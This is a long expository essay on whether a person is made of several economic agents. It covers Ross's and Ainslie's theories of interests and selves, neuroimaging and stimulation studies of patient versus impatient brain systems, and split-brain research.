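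In *The Economic Agent*, Ross gives the example of a smoker trying to quit. Her short-range interest is in smoking now, and her long-range interest is in staying off cigarettes. The short-range interest does better if she also has an interest in going to the bar, where she is more likely to smoke, and the long-range one does better if she takes up jogging. Ross's evidence for the long-range interest is that she puts up with the discomfort of abstaining, which would be pointless if she were sure to relapse.

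An interest lasts only as long as the behaviour it motivates is still an option. A man putting off his tax return has an interest in surfing the web, which lasts until he finishes the return or a distraction that looks more productive takes his attention. Most itches fade if people ignore them even briefly, and Ross writes that in those cases the interest in scratching is the itch.

Interests can bargain because a person treats what she does now as evidence of what she will do later. Suppose the woman will face the same choice five times, ten days apart, starting on day 3. If she considers only the first choice, the £50 is worth 16.7 to her and the £100 is worth 12.5, so she would take the £50. But the five smaller payments together are worth 25.4 and the five larger ones 26.3. If she expects her later choices to match her first, she waits for the £100.

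Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each party gains by cheating once but both lose if they keep cheating. Nobody has to enforce the agreement, because if she takes the first £50 she can no longer count on the later payments of £100. Such agreements hold best when a breach is easy to recognise. A smoker who allows herself no cigarettes knows that any cigarette is a breach, but if she allows herself a few, she can renegotiate whenever she wants another.

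The agreement can also fail. If the woman could still change her mind on day 5, when the first £50 is immediately available, she would value the five smaller payments at 59.8 and the five larger ones at 31.7, so she would take the £50.

Ainslie's account therefore ends the regress of arbiters, because the amounts and delays of the rewards determine which interest prevails. But the arithmetic does not require two parties. One woman with one value of k, who adds up the rewards she expects, makes all the same choices, so Ross needs a further argument to show that her interests are agents.

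### Ross's argument

Ross stated the argument most compactly in *The economic and evolutionary basis of selves* (2006) and developed it in his later chapter. The argument has four steps.

1. In economics, an agent is anything whose choices are consistent enough to fit a few axioms. It ranks its options without going round in circles, and if it gives up one thing for another, it doesn't later pay to reverse the exchange. The axioms don't mention people or brains. Ross counts a starfish as a perfectly respectable agent, although it has no brain.
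2. Whole people fit the axioms only for stretches of time. The woman who waits for £100 on day 0 and takes £50 on day 5 breaks them, although she is consistent within each period. An insect does better, because its preferences don't appear to reverse over its life, so an economist can model the whole insect as one agent.
3. A person is therefore more like a country than like a basic economic agent. When a country's trade policy is inconsistent, economists explain it by the dealings of producer lobbies and politicians. They treat a firm in the same way, by separating the chief executive from the shareholders.
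4. Since consistency doesn't come naturally to people, something has to produce as much of it as they have. Ross's answer is the self, a story about a person that she and others tell and that social pressure keeps stable.

The first step requires an agent to be consistent, which may seem odd given that behavioural economists have spent decades showing that people are inconsistent. Ross allows for limited, local contradictions, but he argues that if a system's goals contradicted one another across the board, nobody could have evidence that it was pursuing goals at all. He thinks people resist this conclusion only because they assume in advance that a human organism must be an agent.

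The second step is less informative than it seems, because an observer can divide almost any inconsistent behaviour into consistent stretches, much as Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler could fit any pattern of choice by adding rankings. If each stretch counts as an agent, finding several agents in the woman shows only that she changed her mind. Ross could reply that good divisions predict something new. Dividing the smoker into interests, for example, leads an observer to expect that going to the bar will weaken her resolve.

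The comparison with a country has the same limit as Thaler and Shefrin's comparison with a firm, because an observer can infer the smoker's interests only from what the smoker does. The third step makes it reasonable to look for parties inside a person, but it doesn't show that any exist.

### The self as a story that others help to write

Ross distinguishes selves from interests. He uses "self" to mean roughly an individual human personality, which he compares to a character in a novel, an idea he takes partly from Dennett. A person acquires a self as she and the people around her describe what she is like, and she then has to act in keeping with that description.

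They do this because they need to predict one another. Two people can't coordinate unless they have roughly the same idea of what each will do. Nor can a person keep her dealings with different people separate, because her friends notice how she treats a stranger and infer how she will treat them. Everyone therefore has an interest in keeping everyone else fairly stable. People reward stability with smiles and punish its absence with frowns, rolled eyes and refusals to talk, which take almost no effort but hurt a good deal.

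People don't demand complete consistency, and they call someone who shows it boring or even obsessive. A self can also become a burden. Ross explains the mid-life crisis as an attempt to withdraw part of what one has invested in one's story. The parts of the story depend on each other, so the person loses things he meant to keep.

Institutions add to the pressure. If someone keeps spending more than she earns, her credit rating falls, which inconveniences her now and not only in old age. Ross thinks most people who save for retirement do so largely because of arrangements like this.

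On Ross's account, the self works by changing the rewards rather than by acting as another arbiter. Suppose the woman has told a friend she will wait for the £100. On day 5 the £50 is worth 50 to her and the £100 is worth 16.7. If her friend's disapproval would reduce the value of taking the £50 from 50 to 10, she waits. The disapproval matters because it is as immediate as the £50. Ross describes willpower in general as finding short-range interests that favour the same choice as the long-range ones.

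### Four kinds of model

Ross's 2012 chapter sorts economists' models of the divided person into three types, the first of which has two versions.

| Type | Who the agents are | How the person comes to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Sub-agents that exist at the same time and want different things | They bargain |
| 1B | Sub-agents that exist at the same time and differ in patience | They compete |
| 2 | Selves that each control the whole person for a while, from microseconds to hours | Each considers what its choice will reveal to later selves |
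| 3 | One agent per person, who has to cope with urges from her own body | She compares the cost of resisting with the cost of giving in |

Type 1 versions are the most popular with brain researchers, and the argument for 1B rests largely on brain imaging. Ross doubts that type 1 versions will last if they identify each sub-agent with a part of the brain.

Gul and Pesendorfer's model of temptation belongs to type 3. Ross expects such models to remain common because they are flexible and useful, but he finds the line they draw between the agent and her urges essentially arbitrary. He asks why a man's urge to put too much butter on his toast should count as something that happens to him, while his longing for a sports car counts as his own preference. In Ross's view, the only justification for the line is that it lets economists keep using standard consumer theory when people seem to reverse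 their preferences.

Ross puts Ainslie's theory in type 2, where a person is an agent only when her successive selves cooperate, much as a firm or country is. The fit isn't perfect, because the smoker's two interests can both last for years, like simultaneous selves, even if only one prevails at a time, like successive selves.

### Why an interest need not be a group of neurons

Ross argues that an interest can be real without being something in the brain. He relies on a distinction from behavioural psychology between molar descriptions, which concern what a whole organism does in its surroundings, and molecular descriptions, which concern how its components work. Interests are molar because an observer identifies them by what the whole person pursues, whereas neuroscientists identify groups of neurons, which are molecular, by where they are and what they compute.

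The two descriptions need not divide a person in the same way. A smoker may light a cigarette from boredom on Monday and from anxiety on Friday. Her brain activity may be quite different on the two days, yet she has the same interest in having a cigarette. Ross compares this to unrelated species that evolve similar features because they live in similar conditions. In people, the conditions that keep a pattern stable are mainly social.

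Groups of neurons can also be agents by Ross's definition, but their interests may conflict with the person's. He describes a model in which a group of dopamine neurons does best by suppressing serotonin circuits. If it suppresses them too much, the person becomes addicted.

People can also compensate for tendencies they know their brains have. In his 2006 paper, Ross imagines a broker who learns that her brain reacts too cautiously to losses. She can rely more on her computer's price estimates, so her trading need not be as cautious as her brain's reactions.

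Ross accepts that the brain limits what a person can do, and that only evidence can show how far descriptions in terms of interests and in terms of neurons diverge. But he thinks scientists should reduce interests to neurons only if they find they no longer need to mention interests, and he sees no sign of this. The argument succeeds against anyone who thinks reduction is compulsory, but it doesn't show that interests exist. That depends on whether mentioning them improves prediction, which is Dennett's standard for real patterns.

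By that standard, the woman with the two payments provides little support for interests, since one equation with one value of k predicts everything she does. But no single curve fits the choices of real people. Like other addicts, gambling addicts care little about the future, but they are unusually tolerant of risk. Most people discount money less steeply than particular things to consume, and they don't discount future supplies of petrol or computer paper hyperbolically. Ainslie's description groups a person's choices by their objects, so it may well predict them better than a single curve would.

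But the evidence would fit equally well with one person who discounts different things at different rates. Ross treats these irregularities as facts about how whole people respond when they attend to different things. That makes them less of a problem for Ainslie's theory, but it doesn't show that there is a separate agent for each thing.

### Ambiguous selves and the debt to Dennett

In *From selves to systems*, Grayot (2019) objects to all models that combine the selves of economics with the "systems" of psychology and neuroscience. He argues that they are ambiguous about what "self" and "system" mean and about what kinds of things they claim exist, and that this can damage scientific understanding. A reader told that "the impatient system won" might think that a brain region was more active, that one want was stronger than another, or just that the person gave in.

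Ross can answer that his distinction between molar and molecular descriptions removes this ambiguity. It does so for interests, but the meaning of "self" is less clear. In the 2006 paper, a self is roughly a whole personality, but one person also has several "future selves" over time, shaped by the games people play now. Grayot's *The Quasi-Economic Agency of Human Selves* (2017) describes persons, on Ross's view, as complex aggregations of selves that arise from outside pressure to regulate behaviour. Anyone counting selves in Ross's work therefore has to specify whether they mean personalities, phases of a personality or interests.

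Lagueux (2008), in *Are we witnessing a revolution in methodology of economics?*, finds that Ross's 2005 book on economics and cognitive science relies largely on Dennett to challenge traditional economics. Against Ross, he defends the foundational role of rationality in economics and methodological individualism, the view that social scientists should explain events by what individuals do.

Economists treat countries as agents, which supports the first step of Ross's argument whatever one thinks of Dennett. They had long used an equation that predicts trade between two countries from their sizes and the distance between them, but they hesitated to accept it as proper theory until they could derive it from a model in which countries behave rationally. They did not insist on also deriving it from the choices of individual people. But Ross's claim that interests are real, and not merely convenient,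 needs something like Dennett's view that a predictive pattern is a real one. Someone who rejects that view can still use Ainslie's theory as an as-if model.

Ross denies that individuals are the basic units of economic explanation, but he still thinks economists should judge policies by how they affect particular people. On his view, an interest can therefore be an agent without being someone whose welfare counts when economists judge a policy.

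### Whether extra agents explain too easily

A third dispute concerns a puzzle about bets. In *The limits of unification for theory appraisal*, Nagatsu (2011) reports experiments in which people compared a likely small win with an unlikely large one. In one pair, the first bet gave a 35 in 36 chance of $4 and the second an 11 in 36 chance of $16. 80 per cent of people chose the first bet over the second, but only 29 per cent put a higher price on it when they stated a price for each. Across all pairs, the figures were 76 and 37 per cent.

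These people seem to prefer one bet when they choose and the other when they set a price, which no single ranking allows. Ross suggested in 2005 that the agents with consistent preferences are parts of people, so one person's behaviour can reflect more than one ranking. A rival explanation from psychology is that people who have to answer in dollars give extra weight to the dollar prize. Ross dismissed this as "Ptolemaic", after the ancient astronomer whose followers kept adding circles to his earth-centred theory.

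Nagatsu defends the psychologists, whose explanation has developed into two separate, testable hypotheses. One concerns how well the units of the information match the units of the answer. The other concerns how a task leads people either to calculate or to go by whatever seems most important.

The charge of adding circles might seem to apply better to Ross. Nagatsu describes the extra agents as an auxiliary hypothesis that lets economists keep assuming consistent preferences even when whole people's preferences are inconsistent. Ross can reply that he didn't invent the agents for this purpose but took them from Ainslie's work on delay, where they had already helped to predict patterns of addiction. He can add that a theory covering both delay and betting explains more with fewer assumptions.

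Nagatsu has a stronger objection. The bets are the same whether people choose between them or set a price on them, and the inner agents are presumably the same too. If a game between those agents determines the outcome, it is unclear why the form of the question should matter.

Nagatsu describes an experiment by the economist Ariel Rubinstein that shows how much the form in which a problem is presented can matter. Students decided how many workers a company should keep. When they saw a table of staff numbers and profits, 45 to 49 per cent of economics students chose the number that maximised profit, but only 13 to 16 per cent of philosophy and mathematics students did. When they saw a formula for profit instead, 73 to 77 per cent of students chose that number, whatever they were studying.

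Even if each student contained a self that cares about profit and another that cares about workers, and the formula strengthened the first, the formula would still be what explained their answers. Nagatsu accepts that a model with several agents could work if it also explained how the presentation of a problem affects the whole person. Ross's later remarks about attention suggest how it might, since a person's surroundings could activate one interest or another. Nagatsu also grants that both accounts may be true, since someone might answer two questions differently because she already had conflicting dispositions.

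### Is an interest an agent?

An interest passes the test of aims easily, perhaps too easily, because it is named after its goal. An interest in cigarettes could not turn out to have a different goal.

It does badly on information. Nagatsu imagines Anne, who buys two packs of cookies because the second is free and decides to eat one pack a week. At home she eats both, while remembering her earlier decision and still finding it reasonable. Her interest in the cookies and her interest in her health share the same information. In the models of Ross's second type, successive selves do have imperfect knowledge of each other, but they mainly lack knowledge of what the person will do next, which an undivided person can also lack.

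An interest has control only in the sense that the person does what it favours. The smoker lights the cigarette herself, using her own knowledge of where she left the matches. An interest in smoking can't itself smoke, so Price's doubt about Plato's appetite applies here too.

Responsiveness is the most interesting test. If the bar banned smoking, the smoker might stop going there and start visiting a friend who smokes. Ainslie's theory explains this change, which resembles the mouse turning left when the cheese moves, without supposing that the interest planned it. She stops going to the bar because those visits no longer bring the reward, and keeps visiting the friend because those visits do. Her behaviour is responsive because she, rather than the interest, learns. If cigarettes stopped being rewarding, the interest would disappear instead of adapting.

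An interest in scratching may persist for a few seconds, and an interest in smoking may persist for decades. An observer can usually identify an interest again by its object, which is an advantage over Pears's proposed sub-system. But two cigarettes a year apart may have little in common except that the same woman wanted them.

An interest is therefore an agent in the economist's thin sense but falls well short of the literal reading. Ross takes it to be a real pattern in what a person does, rather than a part or mechanism that an investigator could find inside her, so it doesn't quite fit the subpersonal reading either.

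### Ross's later view

By 2022, in *Economics is converging with sociology but not with psychology*, Ross had extended his account of selves to minds in general. He sides with those who see minds as structures that people create in one another by stating, negotiating and enforcing expectations. On this view, people shape each other's minds more than they read them. Parents, for example, teach a child to describe herself as having beliefs and wishes, which gives her a mind and a description to live up to.

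Ross has also become more cautious about what agency means in economics. He writes that it amounts to measurable effects at the margin on the choices people make in equilibrium. An interest in smoking would count as an agent if a variable representing it helped predict who buys cigarettes at a given price. This standard is easier to meet, but meeting it shows less about whether the interest is a real agent.

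He now doubts, too, that people discount hyperbolically by default. Researchers can't measure impatience accurately unless they also measure attitudes to risk, and these differ between money, health and food. Ross had already noted another problem in his 2012 chapter, which is that later rewards are usually less certain, so it is hard to tell impatience from doubt. Suppose a man doesn't discount at all but thinks any payment he doesn't receive on the spot has only a 40 per cent chance of arriving. On day 0, the £50 due on day 5 is worth £20 to him and the £100 due on day 10 is worth £40, so he prefers the £100. On day 5, he can choose between £50 in hand and a prospect worth £40, so he takes the £50, reversing his preference as the woman did even though he is perfectly patient.

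This weakens Ainslie's derivation of interests, which starts from the hyperbola. It weakens Ross's own argument less, because that argument requires only that people's choices are inconsistent over time, whatever the cause. But the man with the doubtful payments is consistent, since he always prefers the option with the higher expected payment. An observer who split him into two agents would be mistaken about his beliefs.

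### Where consistency is owed

Millgram (2026), in the draft book *A Life Hack with a Future*, also treats the self as something laid over a human animal, but for him one of its main functions is to mark which beliefs have to be consistent with one another. Suppose one person believes that a restaurant devoted to local ingredients can't be a chain, and another believes that any successful restaurant can become one. They disagree, but neither has made a mistake in reasoning. If one person believes both, she is inconsistent and has to change her mind about something.

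Millgram thinks this requirement is useful because it makes people work things out. Someone who notices that she holds both beliefs may check her reasons, look for evidence or revise her idea of what a chain is. He cites the food company Eataly, which found a way to be both local and a chain. Nobody could do the computing needed to make everyone's beliefs consistent with everyone else's, so the requirement needs boundaries, which selves supply.

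Ross and Millgram both connect agency with consistency, but in different ways. Ross counts whatever makes consistent choices as an agent, so the smoker's reversals suggest to him that she is more than one. Millgram instead draws the boundary of a self around attitudes that ought to be consistent. He leaves most questions about wants and plans to a sequel, but the idea extends to them naturally. When the smoker wants a cigarette and also wants to quit, she feels that she has a conflict to resolve, and her friends expect her to resolve it. If she were two selves in Millgram's sense, her interests would still conflict, but nobody would have to resolve the conflict. The two views are compatible, since she could be two agents by Ross's definition and one self by Millgram's.

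## Patient and impatient brain systems: the scanner evidence

Ross argued that a person's interests need not match any group of neurons, but other researchers looked for the sub-agents in the brain. If one set of regions responded to immediate rewards and another to rewards regardless of delay, that would be the kind of evidence needed to support the subpersonal reading.

The scanner evidence comes mainly from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). Active brain tissue draws in oxygen-rich blood, which changes the magnetic signal. A scanner can therefore show roughly where activity rises as someone makes a choice, but not that the activity caused the choice.

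### Two systems with different patience

In 2004 Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen scanned 14 people while they chose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. The sums ranged from $5 to $40. The earlier sum was due that day, in two weeks or in a month, and the later one at least two weeks after that. At the end, the experimenters picked one of each person's choices at random and paid it on its due date, so everyone had a reason to choose carefully.

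McClure and colleagues started from the quasi-hyperbolic model. In that model an immediate reward of size u is worth u, and the same reward after a delay of t periods is worth

β × δᵗ × u.

δ reduces a payment's value slightly for each period of waiting, while β reduces the value of any payment that isn't immediate by a fixed share. Suppose β is 0.8 and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore over a few weeks. Then $20 today is worth 20 and $24 in two weeks is worth 19.2, so the person takes the $20. If both payments are delayed by another two weeks, they are worth 16 and 19.2, and she chooses the $24.

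The hypothesis was that β reflects an impatient set of limbic regions, the structures most closely tied to emotion and reward, while δ reflects a patient set centred on the lateral prefrontal cortex, the outer side of the front of the brain.

McClure and colleagues identified the impatient set by looking for regions that were more active when one option was money that day. These included the ventral striatum, a deep region that receives much of the brain's dopamine, and parts of the prefrontal cortex near the midline. For the patient set, they looked for regions that were active during every choice, whatever the delays. Many of these handle vision and movement, which any task with a screen and buttons requires, so they kept only the regions that were more active when the choice was difficult. These were in the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex.

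McClure and colleagues then compared activity in the two sets of brain regions when one option was money that day. When people chose to wait, the supposedly patient regions were more active than the impatient ones. When people took the same-day money, the two sets were about equally active. The researchers concluded that the two systems compete, and likened them to an ant and a grasshopper inside each of us. Fudenberg and Levine had cited imaging of this general kind to support their model of two selves.

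The evidence is weaker for the patient system than for the impatient one. Equal activity in a region across all choices might reflect weighing the future, but it might also reflect comparing two numbers or keeping them in mind. Only the last comparison connects these regions with patience, and it doesn't show whether the activity or the decision to wait came first.

### One value for both kinds of reward

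Three years later, Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher analysed similar choices differently in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice*. They scanned ten people choosing between an immediate $20, which stayed fixed, and a larger sum that varied in size and delay. They estimated each person's discount curve from her choices, then used it to calculate what each delayed offer was worth to her.

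Suppose two people can take $20 now or $40 in 30 days, and both discount by Ainslie's hyperbola. The first has a discount rate k of 0.01 per day, so the delayed offer is worth $40 ÷ 1.3 = $30.8 to him, and he waits. The second has a k of 0.1, so it is worth $40 ÷ 4 = $10 to her, and she takes the $20. An impatient system should respond weakly to the delayed offer in both people. A system that registers what the offer is worth to each person should respond about three times as strongly in the first person as in the second.

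Kable and Glimcher found that brain activity tracked how much the person choosing valued each delayed reward. It did so most clearly in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex, all of which McClure and colleagues had assigned to the impatient system.

McClure and colleagues could reply that they had described the limbic regions as less sensitive to future rewards, not insensitive to them. But if a patient system were counteracting those regions, a person's choices should discount future rewards less steeply than her limbic activity does. Kable and Glimcher found that the same discount curve fitted both, and concluded that the brain has a single system for valuing immediate and delayed rewards.

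### Reading the same activity in two ways

An offer of money today is usually worth more to people than the same offer with every payment pushed back. A region that registers value will therefore be more active when money is available today, even if it isn't biased towards the present. McClure and colleagues foresaw this problem and adjusted for value, but they assumed that people discount at a constant rate, which they estimated at 7.5 per cent a week.

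That adjustment may have been too small. Suppose someone discounts hyperbolically, with a k of 0.02 per day, and can have $20 today or $24 in two weeks. The better option is worth 20 to her. If both payments are delayed by two more weeks, the better option is worth 15.6, a fall of 4.4. At a constant discount rate of 7.5 per cent a week, the value of the better option falls by only 2.8, from 20.8 to 18.0. The adjustment would therefore miss about a third of the true fall, and a region that only registered value would still appear biased towards immediate money.

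This can't be the whole explanation. A pure value signal should keep falling as the delay grows, but McClure and colleagues found no further drop in the limbic regions between choices whose earliest reward was two weeks away and those whose earliest reward was a month away. *Delay discounting without decision-making* reports a similar result for people who sorted rewards by when they were due. Their medial prefrontal cortex and striatum responded no differently to rewards in 10 days and in 100 days. However, these people had no decisions to make and may have ignored the difference in delay.

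Immediacy may therefore have an effect of its own. Kable and Glimcher's experiment could not have revealed it, because every choice included an immediate $20. But a single valuation system that gives a bonus to immediate rewards would produce the same effect, so explaining it doesn't require a second system.

Two members of the original team soon moved away from a simple two-system division. Berns, Laibson and Loewenstein (2007) emphasised three mechanisms in choices over time: how a person represents the options, what she feels while anticipating them, and how she controls herself. These are things a person does when she chooses, and none of them requires its own discount rate.

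### Disrupting the lateral prefrontal cortex

A better test of control is to interfere with a region and see whether choices change. In *Lateral prefrontal cortex and self-control in intertemporal choice*, Figner, Knoch and colleagues (2010) temporarily disrupted the cortex with slow, repeated magnetic pulses through the skull. Pulses over the left lateral prefrontal cortex led people to choose immediate rewards more often, but pulses over the right side did not.

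Weakening the left lateral prefrontal cortex did not always make people less patient. Live Science's *Seat of Temptation Found in the Brain* reported no real difference between the groups when both rewards lay in the future, such as $20 in two weeks or $30 in four. The pulses also didn't change how people rated immediate and delayed rewards when they judged them one at a time. If the region were a patient agent, weakening it should have made people less patient whenever they had to wait.

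This looks a lot like the effect of Sripada's imaginary pill. People seem to have valued the later reward as much as before but been less able to wait for it. The region passes the test of control to some extent, since it affects what the person does. But a car's brakes also affect what the car does without having any preference about where it goes, so passing the test in this way doesn't show that the region has preferences of its own.

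Researchers disagree about how the region affects choice. Figner and colleagues interpret it as intervening after the person has valued the options. *Activity in dlPFC and its effective connectivity to vmPFC are associated with temporal discounting* presents scanner evidence that the region changes the valuation at the moment of choice, by influencing the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies low on the brain's midline. On this account, the ratings could stay the same because people weren't choosing when they gave them. Neither account includes a second set of values.

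Later interventions on the prefrontal cortex have had mixed results. People are usually more patient about large sums than small ones, and *Causal Evidence for the Dependence of the Magnitude Effect on Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* reports that disrupting the upper part of the lateral prefrontal cortex reduces this difference. But *Beta-Band Stimulation of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Through tACS Alters Mental Time Travel* reports that applying a weak alternating current to the same area changed how people imagined the future and remembered their intentions, but not how steeply they discounted rewards.

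### Dieters and their food

A study of dieters is closer to the case of the diner and her cake. It is often cited alongside Figner's experiment, but it used only a scanner, so its evidence is correlational. In *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009) asked people on diets to rate 50 foods separately for taste and health. Each dieter then chose between one food she had rated neutral on both and each of the others, and she had to eat her choice from one of these decisions.

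Nineteen dieters counted as self-controllers because they turned down most of the foods they found tasty but unhealthy. Another 18 chose by taste alone. In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with how much the dieter wanted the food. This activity reflected both taste and health in the self-controllers, but only taste in the others.

The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the upper part of the lateral region, was more active when dieters resisted than when they gave in. If it were a patient planner with its own ranking of foods, its activity should also have risen with how healthy a food was, but Hare and colleagues found no such relation. They suggested that this area changes how much health counts in the single value that the other region computes. On this account, the diner has one valuation of each dish, in which health counts for more on some evenings than on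 others, rather than one inner part that values salad and another that values cake.

Scholz, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Can we have a second helping?*, repeated the experiment with 80 people in the Netherlands. Only six met the original definition of a self-controller, so the team relaxed it and compared 15 self-controllers with 65 others. The finding of a single value signal largely replicated. Brain activity again reflected health in the self-controllers but not in the others, although the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Hare and colleagues had not reported that comparison.

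The finding for the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex held up much less well. In the new sample, self-controllers had no more activity there than the others when they resisted, and if anything they had less. Scholz and colleagues could reproduce the original difference between resisting and giving in by using each person's most responsive point in the region. But the same procedure also produced the difference in white matter, the wiring between regions, which should play no special part in self-control. When they averaged activity over the whole region, the difference disappeared.

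### Eighty studies together

Scanner studies with 10 or 14 people are too small to settle much. Lakhani, Souther and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of neural systems underlying delay discounting*, combined 80 studies in which a total of 3,235 participants made choices about money and delay. For each kind of comparison, they counted how many studies reported a peak of activity within 10 millimetres of the same place.

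| What the studies compared | Studies | Where the results agreed most | Share of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| How activity rises with what a delayed reward is worth to the person | 24 | Striatum | 62.5% |
| Choices with an immediate reward against other choices | 9 | Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | 44.4% |
| Hard choices against easy ones | 18 | Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex | 50% |
| Taking the sooner reward against waiting | 14 | Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (a very small area) | 28.6% |
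| Waiting against taking the sooner reward | 24 | Left precentral gyrus | 37.5% |

The last two rows directly test for an impatient and a patient system. If the brain had these two systems, choosing the sooner reward should have gone with activity in the striatum and nearby regions, and waiting with activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex. Neither pattern appeared. The left precentral gyrus controls movement, and in most of the studies that found activity there, people pressed one button with the middle finger to wait and another with the index finger to take the sooner reward. The activity therefore probably reflected which finger they used.

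Studies that found nothing don't enter this kind of count, so Lakhani and colleagues listed them separately. Twenty studies found no extra activity when people took the sooner reward, and 15 found none when people waited. Only two failed to find activity that rose with value. Lakhani and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support distinct systems for impulsive and patient choices.

Kable co-wrote the new meta-analysis, so its result favours a view he has defended since 2007. But the team registered its plan in advance, and it got much the same result with a second statistical method and again after leaving out people with clinical diagnoses. A smaller meta-analysis had found the expected regions for both kinds of choice, but it included only seven studies of people who waited, compared with 24 in the new one.

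*Charting the brain networks of impulsivity* partly contradicts that view. It reports that impulsive choices are associated with activity in the ventral striatum and ventromedial prefrontal cortex. But activity there also rises with value, so the finding doesn't isolate an impatient system. For patient choices, results from different studies did not converge on any brain region.

Later evidence supports McClure and colleagues' first observation better than their conclusion. Offers of immediate money seem to raise activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, though the evidence comes from only nine studies. The regions they called patient also take part in choices between sooner and later rewards, particularly difficult ones. Evidence is lacking for two systems that discount the same rewards at different rates and win or lose depending on what the person chooses.

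### Whether two systems would be two agents

If better scanners did find two such systems, that would support the subpersonal reading, but the literal reading would also require each system to pass the five tests of agency.

The brain systems would pass the test of persistence most easily, because a structure like the striatum lasts for years. They might also have different aims, at least in the minimal sense in which a thermostat has an aim. It is harder to establish that they have separate information. Both would receive the sums and dates from the same screen, so an experimenter would have to show that one system could miss something the other had registered.

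A brain region would also have limited control. Figner and colleagues used magnetic pulses to show that one region affects what a person chooses, but that region can't carry out the choice by itself.

None of these studies tested responsiveness. To do so, as in the experiment with the mouse and the cheese, an experimenter could delay the money whenever activity in the striatum was high and check whether the activity fell. Even if it did, the experimenter would need to rule out that the person had noticed the arrangement and learned to calm herself down. The same difficulty arose for the smoker's interest in cigarettes.

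The account that fits the evidence best describes something even less like two agents. One network tracks how much each option is worth. Other networks become more active when the choice is hard, and they may affect how much weight the future gets. These networks have different jobs, like the parts in Korsgaard's constitution. The valuing network even acts partly as an arbiter, because it combines taste and health into one value. But it has no interests of its own in the result, so no further arbiter is needed to settle a dispute between it and the other networks.

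### Can part of a brain want anything?

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker think that no experiment could show that part of a brain wants something. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they accuse neuroscientists of a "mereological fallacy", a confusion of parts with wholes. We say that the diner wants cake because she asks for it, reaches for it and is disappointed when the kitchen has run out. A striatum can't do any of these things. For Bennett and Hacker, the sentence "her limbic system wants the cake" therefore has no clear meaning, and a scan can't count for or against it.

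Dennett's reply extends his answer to earlier critics of subpersonal explanation. He argues that we have to investigate whether a part behaves enough like a person for a weakened sense of words like "wants" to be useful. We already say that a chess computer wants to protect its queen, and this description helps us beat it.

Scientists can also give an ordinary word a technical meaning. When Kable and Glimcher write about subjective value in the striatum, they mean that activity there rises with a number calculated from the person's choices. Replacing the word "value" with that description doesn't change the finding. Bennett and Hacker reply that scientists then draw conclusions that hold only for the ordinary meaning.

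That answer does little against Kable and Glimcher, but it works quite well against the ant and the grasshopper. In the ordinary sense, an impatient person knows that she could have more by waiting and still wants the smaller reward now. A brain region can respond weakly to distant rewards without knowing about them. Calling the region impatient makes it sound like a party to a dispute, but the scanner has recorded only a weaker response.

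Even if Bennett and Hacker's argument fails and it makes sense to say that a brain region wants something, a difference in blood flow between two kinds of choice is not enough to establish whether any region does.

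## Split-brain patients and people with several identities

The brain regions in the scanner studies constantly exchange information, which makes it hard to treat any of them as a separate agent. In some people this exchange has partly stopped. Surgeons have cut the main connection between the halves of certain patients' brains, and people with dissociative identity disorder seem to have several identities, each with memories that the others lack. Elster advised readers not to take talk of several selves very literally, except in pathological cases. If any sub-agents are agents in the full sense, they are most likely to be found in these people.

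### What the operation does

The corpus callosum is a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres joining the left and right hemispheres. Surgeons sometimes cut it to reduce seizures in people whose severe epilepsy doesn't respond to drugs. *A little history goes a long way* recounts how patients recovered with so few noticeable effects that Roger Sperry, a brain researcher at Caltech, wondered what the callosum was for. Cats and monkeys also seemed normal after the operation, so he designed tasks that trained one eye and hemisphere and then tested the other.

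In the 1960s Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga began testing split-brain patients. Each hemisphere feels and mainly controls the opposite hand, and it receives what a person sees on the opposite side of the point she is looking at. In most people the left hemisphere controls speech. An experimenter can therefore give information to one hemisphere and ask for an answer that depends on the other.

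*New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) gives the example of a patient who, with her eyes closed, can name a comb in her right hand but not one in her left. If the experimenter tells her to use whatever is in her left hand, she runs the comb through her hair.

Other tests give the hemispheres different information at the same moment. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, describe what happens when "hot" appears on the left of a screen and "dog" on the right. The patient reports seeing only "dog". Asked to draw with his left hand what he saw, he draws a fire, and he never combines the two words into "hot dog".

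Some patients seem to pass messages between their hemispheres. Researchers flashed a digit to the left visual field of a patient known as Joe. He guessed aloud while his left hand pointed up or down, until he said the right number. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, point out that this looks like two agents playing a guessing game, but that Joe may simply have known the answer and found it hard to say.

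Dennett (1992), in *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, describes a more elaborate trick from Gazzaniga's research. A patient reaches into a bag with his left hand, feels a pencil and has to name it. Ordinary touch signals from that hand go only to the right hemisphere, but pain signals go to both. Some patients press the point into their palm, so that the left hemisphere, which controls speech, gets a sign that the object is sharp. They then guess aloud, and smile when they get close. If there are two agents here, they know different things but share the goal of naming the pencil.

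### Divided sight and undivided answers

Outside the laboratory, split-brain patients behave like anyone else and report feeling unchanged. Even in the laboratory, the division is incomplete. De Haan and colleagues describe patients who could judge whether two lines, one on each side of the midline, would meet if extended. Patients can also report, in words or with either hand, whether and where a light has flashed. When patients in the early studies said they had seen nothing on the left, they may have meant that they couldn't identify what they saw.

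In *Split brain*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) tested two patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut. As in earlier studies, the patients could not compare items on the left with items on the right. But they recognised the location, orientation and identity of a single item well above chance anywhere in the visual field, and it made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or aloud. This was still true when they felt sure of their answers. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but doesn't create two conscious perceivers.

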